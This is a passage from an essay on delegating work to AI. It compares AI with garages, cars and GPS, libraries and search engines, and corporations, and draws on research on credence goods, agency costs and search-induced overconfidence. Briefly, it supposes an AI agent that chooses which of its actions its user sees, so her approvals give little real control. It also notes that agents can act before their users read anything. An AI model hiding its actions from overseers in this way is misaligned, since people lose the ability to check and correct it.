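The prospect of repeat business mainly affected the diagnosis fee. Mechanics charged the supposed regular customer $37.70 on average and the one who was leaving town $59.75, but the two got diagnoses of the same quality, similar recommendations and similar repair prices. The fee is the one part of the service that customers can easily compare between garages. A garage that wants customers to come back therefore has a reason to keep the fee low, but much less reason to improve work they cannot judge.

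Knowing more about a fault is of limited help to the customer. *Credence Goods Markets and the Informational Value of New Media* (2019) reports a field experiment on computer repairs, in which customers who arrived with a correct diagnosis paid no less than others. The published version, *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), found that online ratings helped people find shops that did suitable work at reasonable prices. Customers did better by choosing a good shop to delegate to than by trying to supervise the repair.

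Holding the seller responsible for the result may help more. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a laboratory market with 936 participants, in which sellers knew what each buyer needed and buyers did not. When sellers had to provide something that solved the buyer's problem, the market achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade. When they only had to charge for what they had provided, which a mechanic can help prove by showing the customer the old part, it achieved 16%, about the same as with no rule at all (18%). When 96 real car mechanics played the sellers, they responded to the rules much as students had, though they were more inclined to do unnecessary work. Guarantees are harder to write outside a laboratory, because a car can break down a month later for an unrelated reason.

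In a German study of 134 garages, also in Kerschbamer and Sutter's survey, only 4.5% charged for a repair they had not done. Most car owners get by with a garage they can't evaluate. They would notice if the brakes failed, but they lose the ability to tell whether a repair was good or just adequate, or whether the bill was padded.

### When walking stops being an option

Even someone with an excellent mechanic may be unable to do without a car. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, described this kind of dependence as the result of a "radical monopoly", in which one type of product displaces the other ways of meeting a need. In an ordinary monopoly, one brand controls a market, but people who disliked the only brand of car could still walk. Illich thought cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because they had shaped the city so that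 hardly anyone could get around on foot or by bicycle.

People can become dependent on cars without anyone planning it. As more people drive, shops move to where parking is cheap and builders put houses further apart. Bus companies lose passengers and cut routes. Each person who buys a car makes walking and public transport slightly worse for people without one, until they need a car for things they used to do on foot or by bus.

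US travel surveys show how far this went for trips to school. In 1969 about 48% of American children aged 5 to 14 usually walked or cycled to school, and by 2009 only 13% did. Part of the reason is that schools and houses had moved apart. But the share also fell among younger pupils who lived within a mile of school, from 89% to 35%, which distance can't explain. Traffic may have made the roads too dangerous, which would support Illich's argument, or parents may have found it easier to drop their children off on the way to work, which would look more like a choice.

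Illich went further and argued that cars did not even save time. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he calculated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, to travel 7,500 miles. This is less than five miles an hour, barely faster than walking. The calculation is a useful reminder of the hidden time a car takes, but a poor measure of what people get from it. A car can get a nurse home after a shift that ends at three in the morning, or let someone take a better job 20 miles away, too far to walk.

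The obvious reply to Illich is that dependence on cars isn't simply a loss. People chose to buy cars almost everywhere they could afford them, often in cities with good trains, and gained access to jobs, friends and countryside that their grandparents rarely saw. But each buyer chose only whether to own a car, not whether the town should keep its bus routes. People who can't drive because of age, disability or poverty also lost options through other people's choices. Workers could similarly lose the option of working without AI if employers came to expect a speed that nobody can manage unaided.

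Radical monopoly therefore affects a different ability than bad repairs do. A driver in a car-dependent suburb knows where she is going and can turn around whenever she likes, but she can't stop relying on the car and walk instead.

### From driver to passenger

A driver can always ignore her satellite navigator, but she needs some idea of where she is to do so for a good reason. Scientific American's *How GPS Weakens Memory* argues that turn-by-turn directions make people travel passively instead of exploring, which prevents them from forming a good mental map.

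There is reasonable evidence that people learn less about a route when a device guides them along it. It is harder to establish whether years of this weaken a person's general ability to find her way. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. In one task, participants stood at the centre of a virtual maze with 12 paths leading outward and landmarks, such as pyramids, around it. They saw the paths two at a time and learned which of each pair led to an object. Some remembered where the object was ("a bit to the right of the pyramids"), and others learned a response ("when I see the pyramids, go left"). The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that people who had learned only the response tended to go wrong.

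Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on the first test after the change. In a second maze, they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. These correlations were weak, between about −0.2 and −0.26. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance, 9 were statistically significant. Heavy users learned both mazes as quickly as everyone else.

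About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS most since the first test had declined more on some measures. The correlation was −0.68 on one maze test and −0.52 for map drawing. With so few people, the true correlation for the maze test could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to −0.91. There was almost no relationship on the companion test.

They conclude that GPS use caused the decline, mainly because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse and so probably hadn't turned to GPS to make up for a weakness. This is a weak argument, because self-rated sense of direction was a bad guide to ability in their own data. It was unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the paths changed. People who were bad at finding their way could have bought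 a navigator without rating themselves as bad. The study makes a lasting effect plausible, but demonstrating one would take a larger study, preferably with GPS use assigned at random.

Even a real decline in navigation skill might be a fair exchange. USC Dornsife's *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating, but that's OK* reports that regular users take longer to complete a route without the device. The loss rarely matters to someone who almost always has a working phone, but it matters more to a driver whose phone dies on a mountain road, or whose GPS sends her down a flooded lane she would have known to avoid with a better mental map.

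Driver assistance goes further, because the car steers and brakes while the human is supposed to watch. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

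The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone, and she looked up about a second before the crash. The board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Airlines had faced the same problem with autopilots decades earlier.

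A single crash with a distracted operator proves little about ordinary drivers, but later research found a similar pattern. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it over a month. The car warned them to pay attention 3,858 times. They soon learned from these warnings to respond before one escalated, but they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

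A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't have to supervise the driving. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the taxi company Waymo, compared the crash rates of its cars over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. So handing over all of the driving can be safer than doing it oneself, or than handing over most of it and promising to watch. The passenger can't steer, but she knows where she asked to go, can follow the route on a screen, and can tell the car to pull over.

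### Which uses of AI are like driving

Much everyday AI use resembles driving. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph reads the result a few seconds later and asks again if it cut a joke she wanted to keep. She stays in control without knowing how a language model works, because she can compare the result with what she wanted.

Giving an AI agent a goal and coming back for the result is more like taking a taxi than driving a car. A passenger who doesn't know the route can lose time or money even if she reaches her destination. In an experiment in Athens by Kerschbamer, Sutter and colleagues, undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides, in sets of three to the same destination at nearly the same time. Drivers took longer routes with passengers who said they didn't know the city. They overcharged 23% of passengers who spoke English and 6% of those who spoke Greek. Most drivers were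 honest even with the foreigners, and the detours added only about 5% to the distance. But passengers couldn't tell from arriving whether they had taken a sensible route. Similarly, a company that charges for an AI agent by the amount of text it processes earns more when the agent processes more text than the task requires.

Other uses put a person in the position of the Tempe operator. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an American council on AI ethics, discusses Maven, a US military system that proposes targets for a human to approve. News reports suggest that the operator has far too little time to check the system's information, and Boyd concludes that the design reduces the human to a button-pusher. A programmer who approves an agent's commands without reading them is in a similar position, with lower stakes. The same product can support any of these arrangements.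 Boyd likens AI to an electric bicycle, which can help a rider go further or let her coast, and a user may use it both ways in one afternoon.

The comparison with cars fails in two respects. A car does one kind of thing, so someone who has driven it around Leeds for a week has a good idea of how it will behave in York. An AI agent that keeps accurate accounts may be hopeless at interpreting a donor's wishes. Both tasks start with a typed request and end with a confident answer, so a user's experience with one may mislead her about the other.

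A driver also doesn't need to understand engines to know that something has gone wrong when she wanted York and ends up in Hull. Delegated AI work, by contrast, often looks successful whether or not it is. When the charity treasurer's agent produces a tidy quarterly report, the totals may match the bank balance while a restricted gift is recorded under the wrong heading. She is more like a customer who drives away from one of Schneider's garages in a car that now starts but is still low on coolant.

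## Libraries and search engines: knowing where to look instead of knowing

Cars replaced a good deal of walking. Writing had begun to replace remembering long before, and Plato recorded an early objection to it in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about 370 BC. In a story that Socrates tells there, the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of letters as a cure for forgetting, and Thamus replies that it will make people forget more. With one step that Socrates adds afterwards, the argument is roughly this:

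1. People who can look things up in writing stop practising their memory, so it gets weaker.
2. A text can remind readers of what they already know, but it cannot teach them, because they cannot question it.
3. So people who read widely without a teacher will seem wise while knowing very little.

Thamus was right in a narrow sense that writing would weaken memory. Few people can now recite a long poem the way professional reciters of Homer did in Plato's Greece, because few need to. That doesn't mean human memory in general is weaker, and Thamus left out what people gained. A reader can compare two accounts of a war line by line, which nobody can do with two speeches heard a year apart. Thamus also went too far in claiming that people can't learn from books without a teacher, since plenty have. But his conclusion that readers would think they know more than they do is hard to dismiss, since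 someone can read three articles about vaccines and feel ready to argue with a doctor.

Socrates thought writing was useful for reminding people who already understood a subject, but he worried about readers who had never learned it.

### Remembering who knows

Even before people could write, they could keep knowledge outside their own heads by asking each other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. Each member of a group remembers some things and, for the rest, remembers who knows them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Internet hasn't so much diminished our memory as tweaked it* gives the example of a married couple in which the wife remembers the family's Social Security numbers and the husband remembers when the cars need an oil change. Together they know more than either could alone, as long as each knows what to ask the other.

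In a 1991 experiment, Wegner and two colleagues asked pairs of people to memorise facts between them without talking. Some pairs were dating, and others had just met. The couples remembered more. But when the experimenters told each pair who should remember which topics, the couples did worse than the strangers, probably because the instructions conflicted with a division of labour they already had.

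Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science* in 2011 on whether people treat computers as partners of this kind. In one, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain." Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected erasure later recalled about 30% of the statements, and the others about 20%. In another experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders with names like "Facts" and "Info". Participants recalled 23% of the statements but 49% of the folders.

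Sparrow and her colleagues took this to mean that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. But the test made the folders easier to recall. Participants had to produce the statements without a cue, whereas a question about a folder mentioned the ostrich and had only six possible answers. The Psychologist also pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet, and that people might have done the same after writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend. If so, the result reflects an ordinary tendency to make less effort to memorise what we expect to have on record.

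Another of the four experiments failed to replicate. People are slower to name the colour of a printed word when its meaning distracts them. Sparrow and colleagues reported that after hard trivia questions, students were especially slow with words such as "Google", as if not knowing an answer had made them think of the internet. A large project later repeated this experiment and 20 others from *Nature* and *Science*. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), 13 of the 21 replicated, and the average effect across all 21 was about half the original size.

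Sparrow objected that the replicators had shown words repeatedly, changed the accompanying memory task, and used outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, redesigned the experiment to meet these objections. After hard questions, his 89 participants took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to other words. He also noticed that the main result in the original paper came from only four words, with Google and Yahoo compared with Target and Nike. With so few responses from each person, chance alone could have produced that result.

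The finding about saving has held up better, but in later experiments people remembered saved facts less well than deleted ones only if practice had shown them that the computer saved reliably. Saving can also help memory. People who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second, presumably because they could stop thinking about the first.

The overall size of such effects is harder to estimate. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. But the individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. The comparisons also mixed memory tests with measures of self-confidence and brain activity, so the average is not very informative. Their more useful finding is that people who already knew more were less affected.

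### Mistaking search results for knowledge

The couple's arrangement works because the husband knows he doesn't know the Social Security numbers. If he thought he did, he would write down the wrong one without asking. A person who relies on a search engine also needs to know what she has left to it.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on whether searching weakens this awareness. In the basic design, some participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even when the comparison group had read the same web pages without having to find them.

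Fisher and his colleagues tested whether the searchers were counting Google as part of what they could explain. They asked people to choose, from a set of brain scans, the one most like their own brain when answering such questions. Searchers chose scans with more activity, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their own heads.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect and found a simpler explanation. People who saw a list of search results with short previews, but did no searching themselves, became as confident as people who had searched. A preview makes the page that follows feel familiar, and people may mistake this familiarity for understanding. If so, the illusion has more to do with skimming than with people confusing the internet's knowledge with their own.

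Ward (2021, *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*) tested how people judge their own memory in eight experiments with 1,917 participants. In one, people answered ten general-knowledge questions, either alone or with Google, and then predicted how they would do on a second quiz without Google. The Google users expected higher scores than the others, but they did no better, according to Reynolds (2021, *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*).

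In another experiment, people answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from memory, answered it from the internet, or never seen it. Google users were more likely than Wikipedia users to say they had answered from memory when they had looked the answer up. Both groups had found the same answers, but a Wikipedia article surrounds an answer with other material that may help people remember where they got it.

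Two small changes reduced the illusion. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* reports that when Ward delayed Google's results by 25 seconds, users were no more confident in their own knowledge than people who had worked alone. Writing down an answer before searching also helped. Each change gives people a moment to notice that they don't know. Google's effect on confidence was clearest after moderately difficult questions and absent after easy ones, when people could tell that they knew the answers anyway.

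Misjudging one's trivia knowledge does little harm in itself, but it matters more when it stops someone from looking things up. Suppose the charity treasurer once searched for the income level above which her accounts need an outside examiner. If she now thinks she knows the figure, she has no reason to search again, and she will miss a change in the rule. She has lost track of what she left to the search engine, much as people can misremember which parts of an AI-assisted text they wrote.

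### Learning from a summary

Someone who uses a search engine normally has to open pages, read them and combine what she finds. An AI system can do all of this for her. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared the two ways of learning in seven experiments with 10,462 people.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes experiments comparing research done with ChatGPT and with Google. In the first, 1,104 people used one or the other to research how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. The ChatGPT users spent less time on the research, felt they had learned less, and wrote shorter, more generic advice. In another experiment, 1,501 people judged both kinds of advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found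 the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, so Google users hadn't simply found better information. Melumad and Yun think people learn from the work of searching. Someone who reads on one page that raised beds are a good choice, and on another that they dry out, has to decide which applies to her garden. A summary that mentions both points does part of this work for her.

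These results are good evidence that people who read a summary and stop there learn less, but weaker evidence about people who have a reason to continue. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, whereas a gardener who has spent £80 on seedlings might ask ChatGPT ten more questions. The comparison also doesn't account for the time the ChatGPT users saved, and shallow knowledge is enough for someone who only wants to know when to plant beans.

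Wider evidence on learning with AI is mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes another experiment in which people researching with ChatGPT reported less mental effort, while those using a search engine engaged more deeply with the material. But according to *The calculator analogy*, four meta-analyses from 2025 found that AI use tends to go with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. The meta-analyses draw on comparisons across many kinds of teaching, so they don't contradict a finding that people learn less from summaries than from searching.

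Evidence of lasting harm is thin. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) searched for documented harms and found 584 empirical papers, only 21 of which were about AI. Most of those 21 relied on self-reports.

### What a library preserves

To find out whether "for the garden" makes a donation restricted, the treasurer could go to a library. She might find a handbook by a charity lawyer, which warns that a donor's note can bind the charity, and next to it a fundraiser's guide, which treats most such notes as non-binding wishes. The catalogue might also list a newer book that another reader has borrowed.

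She may leave without an answer, but she knows that the question is disputed, that the lawyer and the fundraiser may have different reasons for their views, and that there is a newer book she hasn't read. She came across the disagreement without having to suspect it, because the librarian had put the two books side by side for their shared subject. Neither book mentions her charity, so she has to decide for herself which view fits the donor's note.

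This information about where a claim comes from, called its provenance, protects the treasurer though she may understand little charity law. She can notice that a book is 30 years old, or that its author sells fundraising courses, even if she couldn't find a mistake in it.

Libraries have biases of their own. Librarians choose what to buy, and the Dewey Decimal system, which many libraries use to arrange books, long gave most of its numbers for religion to Christianity. Readers can at least see this arrangement and walk to another shelf. They can also misuse a library by copying from the thinnest book.

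A web search offers much of what a library does. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, an eye-tracking study, describes how people choose keywords, look through the results, open pages and compare sources. This takes more time and effort than reading an AI answer, but it gives them more chances to see different views and tell good sources from bad.

An AI answer without sources removes most of these chances. If the treasurer asks a chatbot about the donation, she may get a confident two-sentence answer that the gift is restricted. That claim could be the lawyer's view, a misreading of the fundraiser's view, or a rule from another country, and the answer would look the same in each case.

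### When the AI cites its sources

Many AI systems now attach links to their answers, which restores much of what was missing. Within a minute, and without going to the library, the treasurer can see that the claim comes from the lawyer's handbook, check the date, and read the passage. For someone who checks the sources, an AI system with citations may be better than a shelf of books, because it takes her straight to the right page.

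Many people don't check the original sources behind an AI summary. Melumad and Yun ran an experiment in which an AI system gave participants live web links with its summaries, and they still learned less deeply than people who used web search. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad explains that once people had a summary, they had little motivation to dig into the original sources. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to a public website in the first four months of 2026. Some of those searches were only for simple facts such as the weather, so the figure overstates how often people skip sources that matter.

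Readers of books ignore most footnotes too. But a book's readers all have the same text, so if one reviewer finds a false footnote, the others can learn of it. An AI system usually writes an answer for one person, and if she doesn't open the links, probably nobody will.

Citations also show only what went into an answer. If the AI relied on the lawyer and passed over the fundraiser, a link to the lawyer's handbook doesn't show that anyone disagrees. The treasurer can ask for the opposing view, and will probably get a good account of it faster than a librarian could find the book. But she has to think to ask, whereas in the library she could see the other book on the shelf. Designers could help by having the system mention serious disagreement without being asked.

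Some evidence suggests that AI broadens what people find. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed papers from three large preprint repositories and found that researchers who use language models discover more diverse earlier work. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) links chatbot adoption to more individual exploration of the web. So using AI doesn't have to narrow what people find. Researchers may benefit more than most people, though, because their work gives them a reason to open what they find.

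Chatbots remedy Socrates' complaint that a written text can't answer questions. A reader puzzled by a sentence in the *Phaedrus* can ask for an explanation, and then ask why scholars disagree about it. The explanation doesn't come from Plato, so a reader who wants to know what Plato wrote still needs the text.

### Print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large AI models with libraries and think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. Models let people use information that others have gathered, as writing and print do, and also reorganise it, as markets and bureaucracies do. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were used to train it.

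Farrell and colleagues' comparison with markets helps explain what such a summary loses. A price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number, which a shopper can act on without knowing those facts. But the price can leave out something important, such as the damage from carbon emissions, and nobody can recover the facts from it. They argue that models similarly lose detail from their training data, and are likely to be least accurate about rare or new situations. A model is therefore likely to help the treasurer more with an ordinary invoice than with an oddly worded donation.

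History also gives some grounds for hope. Printing presses spread falsehoods as easily as truths, and people responded with editors, peer review and libel laws. Farrell and colleagues stress that these took long, deliberate effort and repeated revision. The protections the treasurer found in the library, such as named authors and rival books shelved together, also came from people's efforts rather than from the printing press itself. People could build equivalent protections around AI, including good citations, but they can't assume that these will appear on their own.

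One objection to comparing AI with libraries is that AI systems now act as well as inform. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that language models were no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, and treated more agent-like systems as a separate, hypothetical matter. Companies have since built AI agents on language models and given them bank logins. A library user still decides what to do with the information, so a reader who finds the wrong book because of a catalogue error can put it back. An agent can act without that decision, so if the treasurer's agent misreads an invoice, it may pay the wrong supplier before she has read anything.

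Their account can partly accommodate this, because bureaucracies act too. A tax office summarises people's incomes, but it also sends them bills and fines them for paying late. So AI agents may still be a social technology in Farrell and colleagues' sense, but they resemble a tax office more than a library. People therefore need different protections when using them. Someone who gets a wrong tax bill needs an office she can write to, a record of how it reached the figure, and a right of appeal more than she needs a list of the sources behind it.

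## Corporations: handing work to an organisation that acts for its owners

A company can sign a lease, hire staff and sue a supplier, and it can keep doing so after its founders have died. Its owners mostly do none of this themselves. A retired teacher who owns shares in an airline has delegated running it, which she couldn't do herself, to managers she has never met. A company takes actions as well as providing information, like the bureaucracies that Farrell and colleagues compare with AI. Companies are the closest earlier case to an AI agent, and people have been trying to control them for about four centuries.

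### Whether a corporation is an agent at all

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that states and corporations are powerful artificial agents, which people built long before computers and gave control over much of life. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an "artificial man", assembled from parts like a watch. Hobbes thought the state was useful because it could act on a scale that no person could, and would still work with a fool in charge. He didn't think it was clever, since he thought crowds and parliaments were often stupider than the people in them. Runciman concludes that something is an artificial agent if it has the power to act, whether or not it can think. He credits modern states and corporations with helping to make people richer and longer-lived, and blames them for wars, colonial exploitation and environmental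 damage.

Many economists would reject the idea that a company is an agent. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, treat a firm as a legal fiction that ties together contracts with workers, lenders, suppliers and customers. They think asking what a firm wants is as misleading as asking what the wheat market wants, because a firm's behaviour is only the outcome of agreements among many people with conflicting aims.

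In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a case that is hard to fit into this picture. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work, and they could bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
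|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chair takes a vote on each of the first three questions and works out the answer to the last from the results, the company gives up the pay rise, though every member is against doing so. If the members vote only on the last question, the company keeps the pay rise, though each reason for giving it up has majority support. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. He thinks that a group with a lasting purpose will often have to let its earlier judgements decide, because otherwise it will contradict itself and nobody will take it seriously. For example, a party that has promised to spend more on defence and not to raise taxes can't then just vote on whether to spend more on everything else.

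Pettit and Christian List also proved a general result. If a voting procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from the voters, counts all voters equally and treats every question in the same way, it will sometimes produce group judgements that contradict each other. They built a theory of group agency on this result, and critics have attacked the theory on several grounds. Moen points out that members can vote strategically. Employee A, for example, could get the result she wanted by pretending that she can't bear the loss of pay, which would remove the majority on the third question. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) doubt that the theorem's conditions describe how real groups form judgements. The example therefore shows that a company can hold a judgement that none of its members holds, but not how often this happens.

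List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them, that is a provisional reason to think firms and states have goals and beliefs. He also suggests that a company is a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

Companies can do things that nobody in them would have chosen, whether they reach decisions by bargaining or by reasoning. So the teacher with airline shares can't predict what the airline will do by asking each of its managers what they think.

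### People inside a company can refuse

Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman* objects that states and corporations consist of people and can't exist without them, whereas AI increasingly can. Runciman concedes that neither has yet entirely escaped its human make-up. List describes the difference more exactly: people make up a company, so it can do nothing unless some of them act. People only cause an AI system to exist, by designing it and switching it on, and it can then run with little or no human help.

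Any of the people in a company may refuse to take part in wrongdoing. A bookkeeper whose manager tells her to hide a loss can say no, tell the auditor, leak the documents or resign. In 2024 the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported on 1,921 cases of workplace fraud that its members had investigated. Tips had exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis writes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026) that an AI agent, unlike a conscientious employee, is unlikely to object, to report an ethical concern, or to notice that a formally correct instruction is absurd.

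In a company, one employee may also object even if the others don't. Suppose ten employees know about a fraud, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten copies of one AI model do the same work and all respond to the fraud in the same way, each with a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is still only 10%.

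Real employees are less independent than this, since they share a boss and may all fear losing their jobs. Companies have done a great deal of harm with the full cooperation of their staff. An AI developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and the model has no job to lose by refusing. But the developer then decides in advance what the model will object to, whereas a bookkeeper can object to something her employer never thought of.

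### How owners lost control of firms

Owners found it hard to make companies do what they wanted, even with people inside who could object. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that directors who manage other people's money can't be expected to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

By the 1920s the largest American companies had so many shareholders that most had no influence. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, studied the 200 largest non-financial companies and asked who could actually choose each one's board. The existing management had that power in 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth. One person or a small group owned half or more of the shares in only 11%. Some of these classifications were careful guesses, since Means had reasonably reliable information on only about two-thirds of the companies.

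The Pennsylvania Railroad was an extreme case. Its largest shareholder owned 0.34% of the shares, and the 20 largest together owned 2.7%. A small shareholder could go to the annual meeting, where his vote would count for almost nothing, or he could sign a proxy form, which passed his vote to a committee that management had picked. The managers could therefore more or less appoint their own successors. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, in which the Pope chooses the cardinals and the cardinals choose the next Pope.

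Shareholders mostly acted as a rubber stamp, Means wrote. But they sometimes revolted. Shareholders in the Childs restaurant chain threw out its managers, who had reportedly become unpopular by trying to turn customers into vegetarians.

Berle and Means (1932), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, compared investors in corporations with craftsmen who had gone to work in factories. Just as the craftsmen gave up directing their own labour in return for a wage, the investors gave up directing their wealth and might receive only "the wages of capital".

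In exchange, the investor could own a small part of a railroad without spending any time on it. Few families could have paid for a whole one. He could no longer redirect the company, but he could sell his shares. Selling got his money out without changing how the railroad was run, and he would get a poor price if other people had noticed the same bad management.

The proxy committee also illustrates a risk in how people approve the work of AI agents. The shareholders still had their votes, but the managers had arranged how those votes would be cast. If an AI agent decides which of its actions are important enough to show its user, she can approve everything she sees and still have little control over what the agent does.

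### The cost of keeping a manager in line

Jensen and Meckling asked what it costs owners to delegate to someone whose interests differ from theirs. They divide this agency cost into three parts. Monitoring is what the owners spend on watching and restraining the delegate, including through inspections, budgets and operating rules. Bonding is what the delegate spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, for instance by putting up money that he forfeits if he breaks the agreement. The residual loss is what the owners still lose because the delegate's decisions differ from those that would have been best for them.

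Suppose a firm's manager, if nobody checks on him, wastes £100,000 a year on a grand office, contracts for his friends and spending he didn't bother to look into. An audit costs £20,000 and cuts the waste to £30,000, because he knows someone will look and the owners act on what the auditor finds. The agency cost is now £50,000, made up of £20,000 of monitoring and £30,000 of residual loss.

A second audit might not be worth the money. If it also cost £20,000 but saved only £10,000, the owners would be better off accepting the waste. Bonding might be cheaper. If the manager spent £5,000 on a guarantee that reduced the waste by another £10,000, the total would fall to £45,000. Jensen and Meckling use this kind of reasoning to explain why managers often hire outside auditors without being forced to. Investors who expect waste will pay less for a company's shares, so a manager who wants to sell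 shares has a reason to show that he isn't wasteful.

Now suppose the firm's owners have died and left it to their children, who don't understand the accounts. The auditor is as good as before and writes the same report, noting that the firm has recorded the cost of its new software as an asset, to be written off over ten years. The children don't know whether this is normal or a way of hiding a bad year. They ask no questions, the manager notices, and the waste rises to £70,000.

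| | Cost of audit | Waste | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Audit, owners understand the accounts | £20,000 | £30,000 | £50,000 |
| Audit, owners don't understand them | £20,000 | £70,000 | £90,000 |

The same audit used to save the owners £50,000 overall and now saves them £10,000. If the waste rose above £80,000, they would do better to cancel the audit. Most of an audit's value depends on what the owners can do with the information it gives them.

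A principal can suffer a residual loss even though her AI agent doesn't want a grand office, because the definition covers any gap between what the delegate decides and what would have been best for her. Losses from a misread instruction count just as those from a dishonest expense claim do. AI also makes part of monitoring cheaper, since software can record everything an agent does for almost nothing, which no firm could do with a manager. But somebody still has to read and understand the record, and the cost of that hasn't fallen nearly as much.

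### Knowing enough to buy

Companies have the same difficulty as the children when they buy work from outside. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Students who had learned the programming language Pascal, for example, learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students new to programming. On this view, a company's research department makes discoveries and also enables the company to understand other people's.

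Cohen and Levinthal think a company that lets its expertise go can replace it with consultants only to a limited extent, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the company itself, such as what its machines can do and who will have to use a new part. They also describe what they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the absorptive capacity it needs to notice developments that should make it reconsider, and the longer it waits, the more it would have to spend to catch up.

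Their own statistical test of the theory was indirect. They examined whether firms spend more on research when outside knowledge is harder to learn, which does not show that firms with more expertise buy better work.

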